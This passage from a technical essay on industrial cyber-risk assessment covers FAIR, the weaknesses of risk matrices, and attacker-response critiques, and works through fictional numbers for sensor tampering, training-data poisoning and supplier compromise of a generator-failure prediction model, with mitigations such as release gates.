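Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates how often a loss will occur. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) divides that frequency into how often attackers come into contact with the system, how likely they are to act, and how susceptible the system is. Susceptibility depends on the attacker's capability compared with the strength of the system's resistance. In its simplest form:

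losses per year = contacts per year × P(attempt, given contact) × P(success, given attempt)

Suppose a contractor can access the maintenance records on ten visits a year, has a 0.1% chance of falsifying them on any visit, and would go undetected 80% of the time. That gives 0.008 losses a year, or one every 125 years. Now suppose automated scans find a sensor gateway 1,000 times a year, 1% of those contacts lead to a serious attempt, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. That gives 0.01 losses a year, or one every 100 years. The two frequencies are similar, but checking the records would reduce only the first, and updating the gateway would reduce only the second.

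A frequency can be greater than one, so it isn't a probability. If losses occur independently at a steady rate of F a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−F). This is almost exactly 1% when F is 0.01, and 86% when F is 2.

FAIR accounts for intent, which the five factors leave out, by estimating the chance that an attacker acts. Its main weakness is the quality of its inputs. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025) says that analysts have traditionally relied on expert estimates and may need to work with more detailed factors when data are scarce. However, those detailed factors must also be estimated, and multiplying estimates compounds their errors. The original model also didn't specify how much a security measure changes each factor, but the institute has since addressed this in a companion standard.

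For most industrial AI systems, the best approach is probably a small attack tree with yearly estimates on its branches. The tree shows which conditions an attack needs, and FAIR's questions help assessors estimate how often someone will try. Attack potential is a useful check on the chance of success, particularly when assessors disagree about how difficult an attack is.

### What a risk matrix hides

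Many companies then enter the likelihood and impact in a risk matrix, such as ISAGCA's. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating and give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

ISAGCA's example scales can produce the same error. Suppose one attack causes an eight-day outage once in 900 years and another causes a six-day outage once in 11 years. Both count as "likely", but only the eight-day outage falls in the worst severity class, so a matrix would rate the first attack at least as high as the second. Yet the second attack's expected loss is about 0.55 days of production a year, roughly 60 times the first attack's 0.009.

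Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than random choice when frequent events are mild and severe events are rare. Attacks on plants probably follow this pattern, since locking operators out of a screen is much easier than destroying a turbine. Cox also noted that people can interpret the categories differently and give opposite ratings to the same risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example about fuel leaks and favours attack trees with real quantities.

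Matrices remain popular in industry. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* covers a review that found 30 oil and gas papers that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. One practical reason, given in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, is that a matrix quickly shows managers the most significant issues without overwhelming them with detail.

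Better scales can remove some of the faults. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each band's limits are a fixed multiple of the previous band's, because they distinguish better between hazards of very different sizes. ISAGCA's scale is roughly logarithmic, but its "likely" band covers a factor of 100. Splitting that band at a frequency of once in 100 years would put the two outages in different likelihood bands. A matrix is fine for presenting results if the estimates appear beside the ratings, but the plant should base its spending on the estimates.

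### Is it wrong to multiply?

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, also from 2008, Cox criticised a formula that US agencies used to protect infrastructure from terrorism. One of his objections is that the formula leaves out correlations between the three factors.

Suppose assessors think there is an even chance that a gateway is reachable from the internet. If it is, there is a 20% chance that someone tries an attack and a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds. If it isn't, the chances are 2% and 5%. The chance of a successful attack is then 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, which averages to about 5.1%. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt (11%) by the average chance of success (27.5%) gives 3.0%, which is too low because the same open connection both attracts attackers and helps them succeed.

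The error comes from the inputs, not from multiplication. Assessors can avoid it by multiplying the factors separately for each situation, then averaging the results.

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may respond to a risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who learns the defender's ranking and avoids the attacks at the top because the defender will have prepared for them. The ranking then becomes less accurate the more closely the defender follows it.

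Keeping the ranking secret doesn't entirely solve this. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from each attack to 200,000. A standard analysis would concentrate on B because the attacker seems likely to choose it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and try A instead. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while partial protection against both saves 576,000.

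*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the standard approach. In reply to criticism, Ezell argued that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

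Brown and Cox are right that a fixed probability of attack can mislead, especially when the attacker is a state that studies a plant for months. This problem matters less with opportunists, who attack whatever their scans find. Ezell's concern about scale is also fair because few plants could model an attacker's best response to every defence. Assessors can get much of the benefit more simply by asking, after they choose a protection, which route the same attacker would try next and raising the estimate for that route.

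### The generator model with numbers

The following case is fictional, and all its numbers are illustrative. A neural network predicts generator failures from vibration and temperature readings. The supplier hosts the model in a cloud and retrains it every week. The plant wants to know the chance that an attacker will corrupt the model or its forecasts at least once in the coming year. There are three routes:

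- **Sensor readings.** There is a 0.10 chance that someone tries to alter the live readings and reaches them, and a 0.5 chance that the changes then mislead the model. Multiplied together, these give 5%.
- **Poisoning.** Each retraining cycle has a 0.2% chance of putting a poisoned model into service. Over 52 independent cycles, the chance is 9.9%.
- **The supplier.** There is a 3% chance that an intruder at the supplier replaces the model or changes its forecasts.

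If the routes are independent, the total is

1 − (0.95 × 0.901 × 0.97) = 17.0%

The attacker's intent and capability and the plant's exposure affect the 0.10. The model's weaknesses mainly affect the 0.5, the retraining schedule sets the number of cycles, and supplier security affects the 3%. The table shows what happens if the plant changes some of these.

| Change | Sensor route | Poisoning | Supplier route | Total |
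|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Retrain quarterly | 5.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Cut the chance of reaching the sensors to 0.01 | 0.5% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Retrain weekly with a release gate that stops 80% of poisoned versions | 5.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Retrain quarterly and cut sensor access | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Quarterly retraining is the best single measure on these numbers, but the model would drift between updates and miss more real failures. The release gate does almost as well and lets the plant keep retraining weekly, so it is probably the better choice.

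The chance of an outage is lower than 17.0%, because a false forecast does little harm if the generator is healthy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a real failure develops while the forecasts are wrong. The likelihood of a missed failure is then 0.85% a year, or about once in 120 years. With quarterly retraining it is 0.43%, or about once in 230 years. Both are "likely" on ISAGCA's scale.

### When one breach opens two routes

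The supplier both hosts and retrains the model, so an intruder there might be able to replace the model and poison its training data. Suppose every successful attack through the supplier also opens the poisoning route, while the chances stay at 3% for the supplier route and 9.9% for the poisoning route. The 9.9% then already includes the 3%, so the total falls from 17.0% to 14.4%.

This doesn't make the plant safer. The chance that the attacker has both routes in the same year rises from 0.3% to 3%, and having both makes recovery harder. If the supplier discovers the replaced model and restores the old version, that version could still learn from poisoned data at the next retraining.

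Shared causes have a much larger effect when a plant relies on several protections. Suppose a second model checks the generator's forecasts, and an attacker has a 3% chance of corrupting each model. If the two chances are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 0.09%. If one breach at a shared supplier reaches both, it is 3%, or about 33 times as high. So shared causes lower the total chance of a successful attack when an attacker needs only one of several routes, but raise it when several protections have to fail together.

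Assessors can look for these links by listing the accounts, companies and data stores that each route depends on. If two routes depend on the same one, assessors should make a single estimate of the chance that it is breached, then trace the effects on both routes.

### Replacing points with ranges

The 0.2% chance of poisoning per cycle is an uncertain estimate, so a range is better than a single figure. The next table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time while keeping the others at their original values, again assuming that the routes are independent.

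| Estimate | Illustrative range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor route, per year | 0.4% to 24% | 12.9% | 33.6% |
| Poisoning, per cycle | 0.01% to 0.5% | 8.3% | 29.0% |
| Supplier route, per year | 0.5% to 8% | 14.8% | 21.2% |

Better evidence about the sensors and poisoning would improve the estimate most, since those ranges affect the total most. The total is 1.4% if all three estimates are at their low ends and 46% if all are at their high ends, but they are unlikely to all be at the same end. TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk* describes the usual solution, a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and records the results. But if the simulation draws every value independently, it won't account for the shared breach at the supplier.

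Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. Cutting sensor access reduces the total more than quarterly retraining does if the chance of poisoning is below about 0.1% per cycle, and less if the chance is higher. The plant therefore only needs to judge whether the chance is more likely to be above or below 0.1%.

If it can't, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Across the range for poisoning, the total is at most 9.7% with quarterly retraining and 25.6% with reduced sensor access, which favours quarterly retraining. This assumes the cycles are independent, and if most of the poisoning risk comes from one stolen password, protecting that account is better. If the plausible totals cover most of the scale and don't favour any option, the plant may as well set likelihood to one and compare consequences.

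### Does AI need factors of its own?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), says plants that follow ISA/IEC 62443 should face little risk from AI embedded in their equipment. Peter Thermos, a security specialist, says these plants still need validation specific to AI.

Much of the generator example supports Reynolds. Attackers have to reach the sensors or break into the supplier, and zones, access controls and secure updates make both harder whether or not the system contains AI. If good practice cuts the chance of reaching the sensors to 0.01 and the supplier route to 0.3%, those two routes together contribute less than 1% a year.

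However, the total would still be 10.6% if a contractor with permission to write maintenance records poisoned the data by writing false ones. Access controls can limit which records the contractor edits, but they can't check whether a bearing really failed. They also don't change the 0.5 chance that altered readings mislead the model.

Ordinary acceptance tests may also miss these problems. ETSI notes that an AI system may not have a single expected output for each input, so small variations could hide an attacker's changes. Thermos is therefore right that the model needs its own tests, such as attacks through a realistic set of sensors and checks for poisoning before release.

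It is better to ask AI-specific questions within the usual steps, from attempt and access to success, than to add a separate "AI factor". Bitton and colleagues' graph does this by adding training data and retraining as conditions on particular routes. Adding points because a system contains AI would count the same weakness twice if assessors had already included it in the chance of success. It would also add the same points for a model that advises a planner as for an agent that can open valves.

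### When to rate the system again

ETSI tells assessors to repeat the analysis after any internal or external change. For a system that learns, they must also consider how its behaviour may change over time. The events in this table should trigger a new rating.

| Event | Estimates to review |
|---|---|
| A new remote connection, data source or AI feature, or a new permission to write | The chance of reaching the system, and links between routes |
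| A new type of model, base model or retraining schedule | The chance that evasion, poisoning or prompt injection succeeds |
| The model starts to influence control, or the plant removes a manual check or alarm | The chance that an attack causes harm, and the consequences |
| A warning about the plant's equipment or sector, or a serious dispute with a contractor | The chance that someone tries |
| AI completes an attack step that assessors had considered too difficult | Every route that includes the step |
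| A supplier suffers a breach, changes owner or moves to a new cloud host | All routes through that supplier |
| An unexplained loss of accuracy, a failed security test or a suspected attack | The routes that could explain it |

ETSI's rule, taken literally, would require a new analysis after every weekly retraining. A plant can avoid this by deciding in advance which changes are routine. If the new version passes the release gate and stays within fixed limits of a trusted reference, the plant can keep the old rating. If it exceeds those limits, or if someone wants to change them, assessors should review the poisoning route before release.

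When the system changes, assessors usually need to recalculate only the affected branches of the attack tree. A new security measure also counts as a change. For example, a monitoring gateway that protects the sensors may need its own remote connection, so assessors should add the gateway to the tree before lowering their estimate of how likely an attack is.
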